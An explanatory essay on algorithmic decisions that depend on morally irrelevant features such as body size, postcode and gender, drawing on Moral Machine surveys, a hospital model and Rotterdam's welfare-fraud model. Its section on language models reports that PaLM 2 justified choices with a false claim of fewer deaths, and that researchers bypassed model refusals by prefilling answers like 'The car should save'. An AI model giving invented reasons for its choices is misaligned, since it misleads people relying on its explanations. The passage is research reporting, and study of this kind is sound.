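# AI decisions that depend on morally irrelevant features, and how to detect them

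## What makes a feature morally irrelevant to a decision

A feature of a person or case is morally irrelevant to a decision when it gives no good reason to decide one way or the other. Computer systems now help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and some of their decisions depend on such features. Researchers in computer science, law, economics and philosophy study how to detect these decisions and what is wrong with them.

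In the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, body size influenced people's choices about whom a car should save in a crash. A hospital model in Chicago would have allocated extra care partly based on patients' postcodes. Video-interview software gave the same job applicant a different personality score when there was a bookshelf in the background.

Whether any of these features is relevant depends on the decision. Body size matters a great deal when choosing the dose of a drug, but not at all when deciding whose life counts. An ambulance crew needs the postcode, and the bookshelf would matter to someone valuing the furniture.

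A feature can help decision-makers get what they want and still be morally irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry gives the example of a restaurateur who wants to make a profit. Turning away customers born under Scorpio wouldn't serve that aim, so their star sign is irrelevant to it. But if the customers are racists, refusing to hire staff of a certain race may well protect profits, and the refusal is still discriminatory.

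The aim of a decision is also open to question. In their textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan point out that an employer could aim to hire whoever will accept the lowest pay. Two applicants who would accept the same pay would then count as alike, however different their abilities. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) makes the related point that people who build software systems have to choose which factors to mark as irrelevant, and no amount of data settles that choice. A bank that cares more about avoiding defaults than about judging every applicant correctly may knowingly turn away some good borrowers.

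### Reliance, protected attributes and proxies

A decision rule *relies* on a feature if changing that feature, with the other inputs held fixed, changes some of its decisions, regardless of anyone's motives. In symbols, a rule *f* that takes the feature *z* and all its other inputs *x* relies on *z* if *f*(*x*, *z*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *z′*) for at least one *x* and one pair of values *z* and *z′*.

The word "some" matters because testing a single decision can fail to show that it relied on a feature. Lawyers and philosophers often ask whether the decision would have been the same without the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who fires a woman because she is a woman, when a higher manager would have fired her anyway for passing trade secrets to a competitor. She would have lost the job regardless of her sex, but the employer plainly discriminated. Similarly, a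 lending rule can rely on an applicant's address even though many applicants would get the same answer at any address.

A harder problem is deciding what to hold fixed when we imagine the feature changed. The philosopher Lily Hu's argument, as reported in the encyclopedia, uses the case of a man who fires a woman for rejecting his advances. Suppose the employee had been male. If the man is still attracted to the employee, he still fires him. If the man is still attracted only to women, he never makes the advances and doesn't fire the employee. Choosing between these versions requires already having decided whether this kind of harassment counts as treatment because of sex. The definition of reliance avoids this problem because a formula has a definite list of inputs to hold fixed, but it leaves out any effect a person's sex or race had already had on the values of those inputs.

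A *protected attribute* is a characteristic that law or policy forbids people to use as a basis for certain decisions. The Stanford MS&E 125 course book *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability for the United States, though the exact list varies by statute. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as quoted in an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also names language, property and birth, and ends with "other status". Protected attributes are not the same as morally irrelevant features. Some morally irrelevant features, such as bookshelves, are on neither list, and age, which is on the US list, is a fair ground for refusing a ten-year-old a driving licence.

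A *proxy* is a feature that stands in for another because the two are correlated, as a postcode may for race. An employer who fires everyone under five foot ten will dismiss far more women than men without ever mentioning sex. Some people choose a proxy deliberately, for instance by sorting applicants by first name to avoid hiring women. Others use one unintentionally, because machine learning picks out traits that correlate with protected ones whether or not anyone looked for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* therefore treats the question of when and why a correlated trait should count as a proxy as a separate problem. Correlation with a protected attribute does not make a feature irrelevant. In a fire department, the height rule might be a genuine standard of fitness for the work, even though it would still affect women more.

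### Why it is wrong to decide by an irrelevant feature

The most common objection to basing a decision on a morally irrelevant feature is that the feature gives no reason for the decision. An applicant's race has no bearing on how well they will do the job, so it gives an employer no reason to hire or reject them. Benjamin Eidelson develops this objection into an account of disrespect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. On his account, respecting people as equals means giving their interests equal weight unless there is a reason not to. An employer who fires a woman out of dislike for women wrongly treats her sex as a reason to discount her interests.

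Eidelson's account can explain a case that is difficult for the view that discrimination is wrong only because it does harm. Suppose the woman finds a better-paid job at once and never learns why she lost the old one, and her dismissal does not affect other women's standing. Most people still feel that the employer wronged her. The account works less well for software. Eidelson objects to a person's deliberation, and a scoring formula does not deliberate, so the disrespect has to come from the people who built the formula or chose to use it. Sophia Moreau's work suggests how it might. She treats indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking policy falls harder on one group, as a kind of negligence, because people can fail to give others' interests equal weight without wanting to hurt them.

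In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that sorting people by a trait is wrong when it demeans them. Whether it does depends on what the distinction expresses, given history, convention and who holds power over whom. Firing a woman for her sex demeans her because of how employers have used sex in the past, but firing her for the number of syllables in her surname does not. The view explains why sorting by race or sex troubles people in a way that sorting by shoe size doesn't. Critics reply that social meaning has no moral weight of its own. A tourist who unknowingly utters a slur and hurts nobody has broken a convention, but it is hard to say whom the tourist has wronged. By Hellman's test, sorting people by whether they have a bookshelf is probably harmless, while sorting them by postcode might be demeaning in a city with a history of segregation.

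Both accounts have trouble with a feature that is accurate, useful and not insulting. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives the example of Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Amy is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, and leaving her abuser does not make her safe, because women who leave are at particular risk. An insurer that prices accurately will therefore charge her more. Hellman objects that the insurer *compounds* the injustice, because it takes an earlier wrong as its reason for acting and makes the consequences of that wrong worse by adding a financial loss to the physical harm.

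Hellman extends the idea to people who act on the immediate results of a wrong without caring about the wrong itself. Suppose Darnell earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him by race. A lender who decides by income then carries that discrimination into housing. Replacing income with credit history, health and marital status may have the same effect. For Hellman, compounding the earlier injustice is one reason against refusing the loan, but other reasons may outweigh it. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman proposes that courts ask why sex predicts the trait of interest, and presume against using sex if past injustice is the likely explanation.

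None of these accounts seems likely to cover every case. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) finds that the main theories, which appeal to harm, disrespect and unequal social relations, explain discrimination by algorithms less well than they explain the textbook cases, and calls the prospects for any single account bleak.

### Arbitrary rules at scale

Many features are morally irrelevant even though using them insults nobody and has no unjust history. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. The coach applies the rule consistently, but it is still arbitrary because sneaker color doesn't help a team win.

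Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue, contrary to most people's first reaction, that a single arbitrary decision by a private actor wrongs no one. "Arbitrary" could mean unpredictable or bound by no rule, but an algorithm follows rules and gives the same answer to the same inputs. It could also mean that the rule serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A rejected borrower who makes this complaint is in effect telling the lender, "You have a duty to me to pursue your own profits more efficiently." Lenders have no such duty. They do have a duty to keep their promises, including promises about which criteria they will use, and they must not reject people for their race, but violating these duties is wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think, by contrast, that when the stakes are high enough, deciding without a good reason shows a lack of respect for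 the people affected, even if those people can apply elsewhere.

Creel and Hellman judge arbitrary decisions differently when they are made at scale. Human managers have different quirks, so an applicant whom one manager rejects for an arbitrary reason can go to another. If a whole industry buys the same screening software, every employer will reject the applicant for the same arbitrary reason. Creel and Hellman call such a system an algorithmic leviathan. Shutting someone out of most jobs or most loans is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary feature cannot provide one. This can happen without a monopoly. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that outcomes can converge even when different algorithms share only some components. Creel and Hellman propose that firms choose at random among equally accurate models, so that applicants are not rejected everywhere because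 of one model's quirk.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the number of people shut out depends on the number of places, not on the number of algorithms. For example, three candidates might apply to two firms that hire one person each, in turn. If the firms share an algorithm, it could rank the candidates in six ways, and any given candidate is left without a job in two of them, or one in three. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate is left without a job in twelve, which is also one in three. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, since every outcome traces back to one ranking.

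The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if every firm took everyone above a set score, an applicant would have better odds with many algorithms than with one, but they reply that this amounts to imagining more jobs. That reply is fair for jobs but weaker for lenders who approve everyone above a cut-off, because the number of loans can grow with the number of people who qualify. Creel and Hellman's worry therefore seems better founded for credit than for hiring.

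### Three situations that call for different tests

An irrelevant feature can affect a decision in different ways, and a test that detects its influence in one situation may be useless in another.

Sometimes the feature predicts nothing outside the data a model learned from. Suppose the slower runners in the coach's pool happen to like red sneakers and the faster ones blue, but no other pool shows this pattern. This is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. Developers routinely hold back part of their data to test the model on cases it has not seen, which catches most patterns that are due to chance. But the held-back data comes from the same source as the rest. If the way people gathered the data produced the pattern, both parts will contain it, and only data from elsewhere will reveal it.

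Other features predict well but still should not count. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan change their example so that runners with bigger feet really are faster, and a single supplier sells every sneaker below size 8 in red and every larger one in blue. Color now reliably predicts speed, and new data will confirm it. It is still a foolish way to choose a team, and it will fail when the supplier changes the colors. Amy's insurance premium raises the same difficulty with more at stake. Similarly, many US states limit how far car insurers may consider a death in the family, although bereavement can lead to financial hardship and so make a claim more likely. Measuring accuracy will not reveal what is wrong with using such features. An investigator has to show that a decision rule relies on the feature, and then argue on moral grounds that it shouldn't.

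Some features are in the rule because a person put them there. Benefits agencies turn written eligibility policies into software, and employers program minimum qualifications, with no machine learning involved. Anyone who can read the code can see whether it uses a feature. Reading the policy is not enough, because programmers may decide for themselves what a vague instruction means. People can still dispute whether the rule should use the feature, and the record may not help much. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose study Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss, found that housing authorities rank veterans above households with especially heavy rents, though helping those households seems closer to the basic purpose of housing assistance. The officials may have had good reasons, but officials rarely state such reasons in their deliberations.

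### The loan example

An invented lending rule, small enough to check by hand, puts these terms to work. Each applicant has a payment record *R*, a whole number from 0 (worst) to 9 (best), and every value is equally common. Each applicant lives in one of two districts, *Z* = 1 or *Z* = 0. The lender approves the loan when

*R* + 2*Z* ≥ 7.

An applicant in district 1 needs a payment record *R* of at least 5, and an applicant in district 0 needs at least 7, so living in district 1 is worth two points. Repayment depends only on *R*. People with *R* of 6 or more repay, and everyone else defaults.

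The applicants also fall into two equally large groups, *A* = 0 and *A* = 1, which stand for a protected attribute such as race. The rule does not use group as an input. Payment records have the same distribution for every combination of group and district. The groups differ only in where they live, with 80% of group 0 in district 1 and 20% of group 1. The numbers for 200 applicants are as follows.

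| | District *Z* = 1 | District *Z* = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group *A* = 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Group *A* = 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

At each value of *R* there are ten applicants from each group. Eight from group 0 and two from group 1 live in district 1.

The rule relies on district even though district has no bearing on repayment here and so gives the lender no good reason to approve or refuse anyone. District is also a proxy for group, since four in five applicants from district 1 belong to group 0. The formula would look the same whether a programmer had typed in the two-point bonus or a learning algorithm had fitted it to old records in which people from district 1 happened to repay more often. A rejected applicant would see only a completed form and a refusal.

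## Surveys on body size and whose life to save

Researchers have to infer from people's choices whether body size affects whom they would save, because people have no written formula to read, unlike the lender in the loan example, whose formula visibly adds two points for district. The largest attempt to do this is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, in ten languages.

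### How the Moral Machine measured a preference

Each visitor sees two outcomes of the same accident. If the car stays on course it kills one group, and if it swerves it kills another. The visitor clicks on the outcome they think is better. Each group has one to five characters from a set of 20 that includes a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a criminal and a dog.

A session consists of 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other twelve are split evenly among six features: species, number of lives, age, gender, social status and fitness. In every dilemma, the software also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

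In their fitness dilemmas, Awad and colleagues used three body types: a "large" man or woman, an ordinary man or woman, and an athlete. The two sides always have the same number of people and the same mix of sexes. For example, two large women might be in the car's path and two female athletes in the other lane. The published result pools all three pairings of these types, so it mixes a preference against large people with a preference for athletes over everyone else.

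To measure how much a feature mattered, the researchers computed its *average marginal component effect*. They treated each group in each dilemma as one observation and recorded whether the visitor spared it. The effect of fitness is then

P(spared, if the group is fitter) − P(spared, if the group is less fit),

averaged over everything else that varied. Every fitness dilemma has one fitter and one less fit group, and the visitor saves exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, give the effect as 0.16, which means that visitors saved the fitter group about 58% of the time and the less fit group about 42%. The effects of all nine features are as follows.

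| Visitors tended to spare | Effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

The preference for fitter characters was much smaller than the preference for the young, but it was widespread. Nearly half a million visitors filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Awad and colleagues split them by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and no split reversed the direction of any of the nine effects. More religious visitors gave fitness slightly less weight. The preference for fitter characters was especially strong in a cluster of Latin American countries and places with French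 influence. Visitors chose to come to the site, so they don't represent their countries, and the researchers warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what societies want.

An average effect above zero shows that body size changed some decisions, but not how many people it influenced. An effect of 0.16 could arise if one visitor in six always saved the fitter group and the rest ignored fitness, or if everyone slightly favoured athletes. Even an effect of zero could result from two groups whose opposite preferences cancel out.

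The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers set up the choices. In the loan example, the lender approves 50% of applicants from district 1 and 30% from district 0, so the effect of district is 0.20. Suppose instead that the lender has one loan and two applicants, one from each district, and gives it to whoever has the higher *R* + 2*Z*, tossing a coin if they tie. The applicant from district 1 gets the loan 68% of the time, and the effect rises to 0.36, although district is still worth two points. Similarly, Awad and colleagues calculate that the effect of fitness would have halved if they had given equal weight to dilemmas with similar characters on both sides. The numbers in the table are useful for comparing features within the experiment, but 0.16 is not a general measure of how much people care about body size.

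### The German rule against personal features

A year before the Moral Machine results came out, a German government commission rejected choosing victims by body size. The transport minister had asked the commission, which was chaired by a former constitutional judge and included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives, to draw up ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features when an accident is unavoidable. It lists age, gender and "physical or mental constitution", which clearly includes body size. Under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the overall number of injuries may be justifiable, and rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property.

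The public and the commission therefore agree on saving people before pets, and they may agree on saving more lives. They disagree about age, gender and fitness. Awad and colleagues concentrate on age, where the public's preference is strong. They think a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why and will face a backlash when a car kills children, but they do not claim that governments should follow public opinion. A government that refuses to favor athletes would probably face much less backlash.

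The commission also doubted that anyone should settle such choices in advance. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court can look at the circumstances afterwards and decide that the driver was not to blame. A programmer has to decide before the situation arises. The commission concluded in Rule 8 that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".

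The commission holds that a car should not compare the worth of the people in front of it at all, and a survey in which 58% of choices conflicted with that position is not evidence against it. Some visitors to the Moral Machine may have saved the athletes because athletes probably have more years to live, but the site did not record their reasons. Even if that was their reason, rule 9 also excludes age, which is a much better guide to remaining years than body size is.

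### Does a forced choice create the preference?

Visitors to the Moral Machine have no way to say that body size should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this design makes people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They imagine a version that makes visitors choose between black and white people. The totals might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude from them that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

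To test the objection, Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how designers should program self-driving cars, taking one feature at a time. Some participants had to choose between two groups, as on the Moral Machine, and their answers closely matched the original results. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of the participants who had to choose saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment preferred it.

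The wording may have raised support for equal treatment, because the first two options mentioned killing and the equal-treatment option did not. In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded that option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. When the people differed in fitness, 88.8% chose this option. According to Paulo and colleagues, support for treating young and old equally was 61.1%, down from 77.3% in the first study. In a third study, participants were asked which car they would prefer to allow on the road, and 89.9% chose one that considered only things like the number of lives over one that also considered age, gender and status.

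In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers point out that visitors could ignore body size by deciding every fitness dilemma on some other feature, for instance by always keeping the car on course. If everyone had done this, the effect of fitness would have been zero. They also note that the equal-treatment option can sound much worse when worded differently, because a car that treats children and elderly people equally is also one that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

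The researchers then reported previously unpublished data. After finishing a session, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each feature should count, with the middle meaning that the feature should not count at all. The sliders started at positions estimated from the visitor's own choices. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong. The most common answer for fitness was the middle of the scale.

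The two sides therefore disagree about age but hardly about body size. Paulo and colleagues suspect that visitors may have left sliders near their starting points to stay consistent with earlier choices. If so, the slider results understate the support for ignoring fitness, because the slider started away from the middle for visitors who had saved more athletes. Paulo and colleagues also point out that "equal treatment" could mean either ignoring personal features or choosing at random, which would kill the larger group about half the time. This ambiguity is a serious problem for questions about the number of lives, but it hardly matters for fitness, since the Moral Machine's fitness dilemmas always put equal numbers on each side and a coin toss also ignores body size.

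Forced choice does not seem to fully explain the effect of 0.16, since visitors could have avoided producing it. More likely, many people favor athletes when they have to choose quickly but reject that preference when asked about it directly. The Moral Machine researchers say something similar about social status. Visitors favored executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but mostly set the slider to equal treatment, and the researchers suggest that visitors would be unhappy if anyone acted on this bias.

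### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because carmakers are considering using these models in vehicles. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) described each accident in words and asked the models to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the smallest Llama 2 model received 50,000 scenarios each, and GPT-4 received 10,000 because of cost. All except Llama 2 mildly favored the less fit characters, whereas people had favored the fitter ones.

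Takemoto also asked PaLM 2 to explain cases where it had saved the less fit group. It often answered that this would result in fewer deaths, which was false because both groups were the same size.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, with 50,000 scenarios for some, 10,000 for many others and 5,000 for OpenAI's o1. The table shows their rounded results for fitness. A positive number means that the fitter group survived more often.

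| | Effect of fitness |
|---|---|
| Human visitors to the Moral Machine | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | −0.2 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 version | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o, most versions | −0.1 |
| Gemini | −0.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku | about −0.5 |

An effect of −0.5 means the less fit group survived in about three dilemmas out of four. These models therefore gave body size far more weight than people did, but in the opposite direction. bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the models may have learned from their training data to protect vulnerable people, then applied that principle too rigidly. Favoring large people makes someone's survival depend on their body just as favoring athletes does, even if it seems kinder, and the German rule forbids both.

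The results for GPT-3.5 also show that an update can reverse the effect. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the table, and there is little reason to expect their successors to have the same preferences.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested whether the answers depend on language. They wrote 460 short dilemmas in English, translated them into a total of 107 languages and presented the two options in both orders, for 98,440 scenarios. They tested 19 models, including versions of GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Models that were far from human preferences overall also tended to be far from them on fitness, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to human preferences overall. In one group of languages, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it saved the fitter characters about half the time,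 showing almost no preference. Whether body size counted therefore depended partly on the language of the question, which is also irrelevant to whose life should be saved.

The objection about forced choice applies even more strongly to this experiment. Newer models often refuse to choose between human lives, especially when the characters differ in a sensitive feature such as gender. Jin and colleagues got around many of these refusals by starting the answer with something like "The car should save" and letting the model complete the sentence. Takemoto's first study left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it gave almost no valid answers. If a model declines to rank people by body size when it is allowed to decline, the measured preference may be a poor predictor of how it would behave in ordinary use.

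*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), the most recent of these studies, covers 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most answered 10,000 scenarios, but those that write out long reasoning before answering got 5,000. Takemoto combined all nine effects into a single distance from the human results, which shrank by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size. The paper analyzes only this combined distance and reports the effect of fitness only in an online data table, so its main finding could hold whether larger models give body size more weight or less.

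### Why the human average is a doubtful target

The studies by Takemoto and bin Ahmad measure how far a model is from human preferences with the formula

*D* = √[(*a*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*a*₉ − *h*₉)²],

where *a*₁ to *a*₉ are the model's nine effects and *h*₁ to *h*₉ are the human ones. Jin and colleagues use a similar formula with six features. A smaller distance counts as better alignment, meaning closer agreement with human preferences. But the human effect of fitness is 0.16, so a model that ignores body size completely is further from the target than one that favors athletes slightly. A model with an effect of 0.32, twice the human figure, scores exactly as well on fitness as a model with an effect of zero.

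The problem is larger when we consider all the features that the German rule excludes. Imagine a program that gives no weight to age, gender, fitness or social status and matches the human results perfectly on the other five features. Its distance from the human average would be

√(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.63.

The closest model that bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of about 0.6. A program that strictly followed rule 9 would therefore score no better than GPT-4, which favored women over men about three times as strongly as people did. Most of the program's distance would come from ignoring age, but ignoring body size would add to it.

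It is also unclear which human average a model should match. People's choices in the dilemmas give fitness some weight, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore it. A model that matched the choices would copy a preference that many of the people who made them would probably reject.

The researchers acknowledge some of these difficulties. Jin and colleagues say that the human data describe how people respond, not how a system should act. Takemoto likewise says that the distance measures agreement with an average taken mostly from Western participants, not with a universal moral standard. Yet the same paper goes further than the measure justifies by treating a smaller distance as better moral judgment and suggesting its use in helping to decide which models are reliable enough for safety-critical work.

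Awad and colleagues argue that people will not buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' ethics unacceptable. This gives designers a reason to find out what the public thinks, but not to copy every preference they find. Comparing a model with the human average may be informative for species and the number of lives, but a better test for body size would be how close its effect on the model's decisions is to zero.

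### Kidney allocation

Researchers can also use surveys to decide what goes into a rule. Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public which patient features should count in allocating kidneys, then built the answers into a matching algorithm.

A feature can get into a rule through a survey and still be irrelevant to the decision. The lender in the loan example could survey local residents, find that most of them would rather lend to people from district 1, and add two points to those applicants' scores. The rule would have public support, but district would still have no bearing on who repays. Similarly, suppose a survey made people choose between transplant patients who differed only in body size, and size had no effect on the transplant's success. A slight preference for athletes could still become a precise weight in the algorithm. Survey designers have considerable influence because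 they choose which features to ask about and whether respondents can say that a feature should not count.

The answers may also depend on what respondents have just heard about themselves. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants answered 14 questions and then received an assessment of their moral outlook, supposedly from an AI but in fact chosen at random. They then saw 20 pairs of patients who needed a kidney and chose one patient from each pair. Participants who had been told that they would care more about life expectancy gave more priority to patients with a higher life expectancy. The effect was stronger when the assessment appeared to come from expert psychologists. An algorithm built on these answers would give life expectancy extra weight because of a made-up assessment that had nothing to do with the patients.

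## Postcodes, welfare files and hiring records in deployed systems

If investigators can get hold of a program that makes decisions, they can find out which features it relies on by reading its rule, listing its inputs and changing them one at a time. If the owner keeps the program secret, they can still collect its decisions and compare how different groups of people fared. This comparison shows which groups lose out, but very different rules can produce the same gap between groups.

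### A length-of-stay model in Chicago

At the end of 2017, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals began training a model to predict how long patients would stay. Marshall Chin, a physician there who studies health-care ethics, explains in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal* that the hospital planned to assign a case manager to each of the patients most likely to go home early. The case managers would remove anything that might delay discharge.

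Nordling reports in *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* that the team used three years of patient records and at first looked only at clinical data. When they added other information, postcode turned out to be one of the best predictors. The scientists were puzzled that an address should affect a hospital stay, so they checked where the patients with long stays lived and found poor and mostly African American neighborhoods. Using these predictions, the hospital would have sent its case managers mainly to richer, whiter and better-educated patients, who were already likely to leave early. Chin says the team were "horrified". They took the problem to the hospital's diversity and equity committee and began to press for formal checks on later projects.

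The team did not find out why the stays differed, but Nordling mentions two possibilities. Patients from poorer areas may have been sicker when they arrived, in which case the postcode was a crude substitute for how sick they were, which the hospital could try to measure directly. Or doctors may have been less likely to prescribe them the drugs they needed. In that case the model would have given these patients less help because they had already received worse care. Hellman calls this compounding an injustice.

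Deleting the postcode might not have been enough. Chin points out that poorer patients often split their care between hospitals, so any one hospital has less complete records for them and probably makes less accurate predictions. Apart from its inputs, the plan was also flawed because it gave help to the people with the shortest predicted stays. If the hospital had sent case managers to those with the longest predicted stays, the same postcode would have directed help toward the poorer neighborhoods.

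*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt, Chin and colleagues, 2018) sets the case in an imagined hospital. One remedy it discusses is *equal allocation*, which gives each group a proportionate share of the case managers, perhaps after adjusting for differences in illness. A hospital could do this by setting different cut-offs for different groups, without knowing why the stays differed, but whatever was keeping some patients in hospital longer would still be there.

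The Chicago team caught the problem before any patient lost help, which a comparison of outcomes could not have done. They caught it because they had built the model and asked why one input was so useful. Chin does not say how much the postcode improved the predictions, so it is hard to judge what the hospital would have given up by leaving it out.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Outsiders rarely get to read a rule this way. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organization, spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for the code, training data and finished models used to assess people's risk of fraud. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam granted this level of access. The city handed over the code and a list of inputs, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but it had sent charts as a web page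 whose source code turned out to contain the records, without names or postcodes.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam gave each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1, using a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked a year on average. Some people only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

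The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighborhood and a series of entries about money problems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article produced by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, also lists the length of a person's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. Another 54 inputs recorded caseworkers' opinions. One was a comment box, which the software converted to 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if the box was empty. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note praising their determination. An input that doesn't distinguish praise from criticism seems to give no reason to suspect fraud.

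About 20 of the inputs concerned language, though none were race, ethnicity or place of birth. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam eventually concluded that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have trouble reading and writing.

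The effect of each input was harder to see in the Rotterdam code than in the loan example's formula. The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions about their characteristics. A tree could sort women by whether they had children and men by how well they spoke Dutch, so being male could raise one person's score and lower another's.

The journalists therefore ran experiments on the model, counting anyone above the cut-off for the top 10% of scores as flagged. They began by comparing real groups. If *D* = 1 means that the model flags a person and *G* is the person's group, the flagging rates are equal when

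P(*D* = 1 | *G* = 1) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = 0).

A difference in these rates could come from other features that vary with the group. So the journalists also asked whether the rates were equal among people with the same other characteristics *C*:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = 1, *C* = *c*) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = 0, *C* = *c*).

To test this for gender, they made two copies of the 12,707 training records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Only gender differed between the copies, so any change in a score came from the gender input. This applies the definition of reliance to a working system. The two comparisons gave different results.

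| | Comparing real people | Changing only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score, compared with men's | 0.01 higher | almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents' share of flagged people, compared with their share of the data | 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Chance of a flag without the Dutch-language requirement, compared with having passed it | almost 2 times | more than 1.5 times |

Most of the excess among parents came from characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. But for women, the gender input raised scores while their other characteristics partly offset this, so comparing real women with real men would have understated how much the model relied on gender. Age had the largest effect of any single input. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 for the oldest people to 0.559 for the youngest.

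A difference of just 0.02 in a score can move a person a long way up the list. The journalists took a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number meant a higher risk. People above 27,000 were at risk of investigation. Changing the man to a woman raised the rank by 4,542 places. Two children added 2,134 places, the end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The resulting single mother ranked above 28,700. A second invented person, an Arabic speaker who shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighborhood and whose caseworker doubted he would find work, also ranked above 27,000.

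These experiments show that the model relied on gender, age and language. They can't show whether women or young people on welfare really broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of its past investigations. The journalists also warn that changing one input can produce unlikely combinations, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, and that they tested only the last of several versions.

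There is good reason to doubt that the model learned much about fraud. About half the people in its training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had chosen some people in the data after anonymous tips and others in themed checks, for example on all the men in one area. If tips tended to be about women and themed checks about men, the model could have learned a difference that came only from how investigators chose their cases. Youth raised the score more than anything else, but only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. The records also counted honest mistakes as fraud. In the city's own evaluation, the model did 50% better than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

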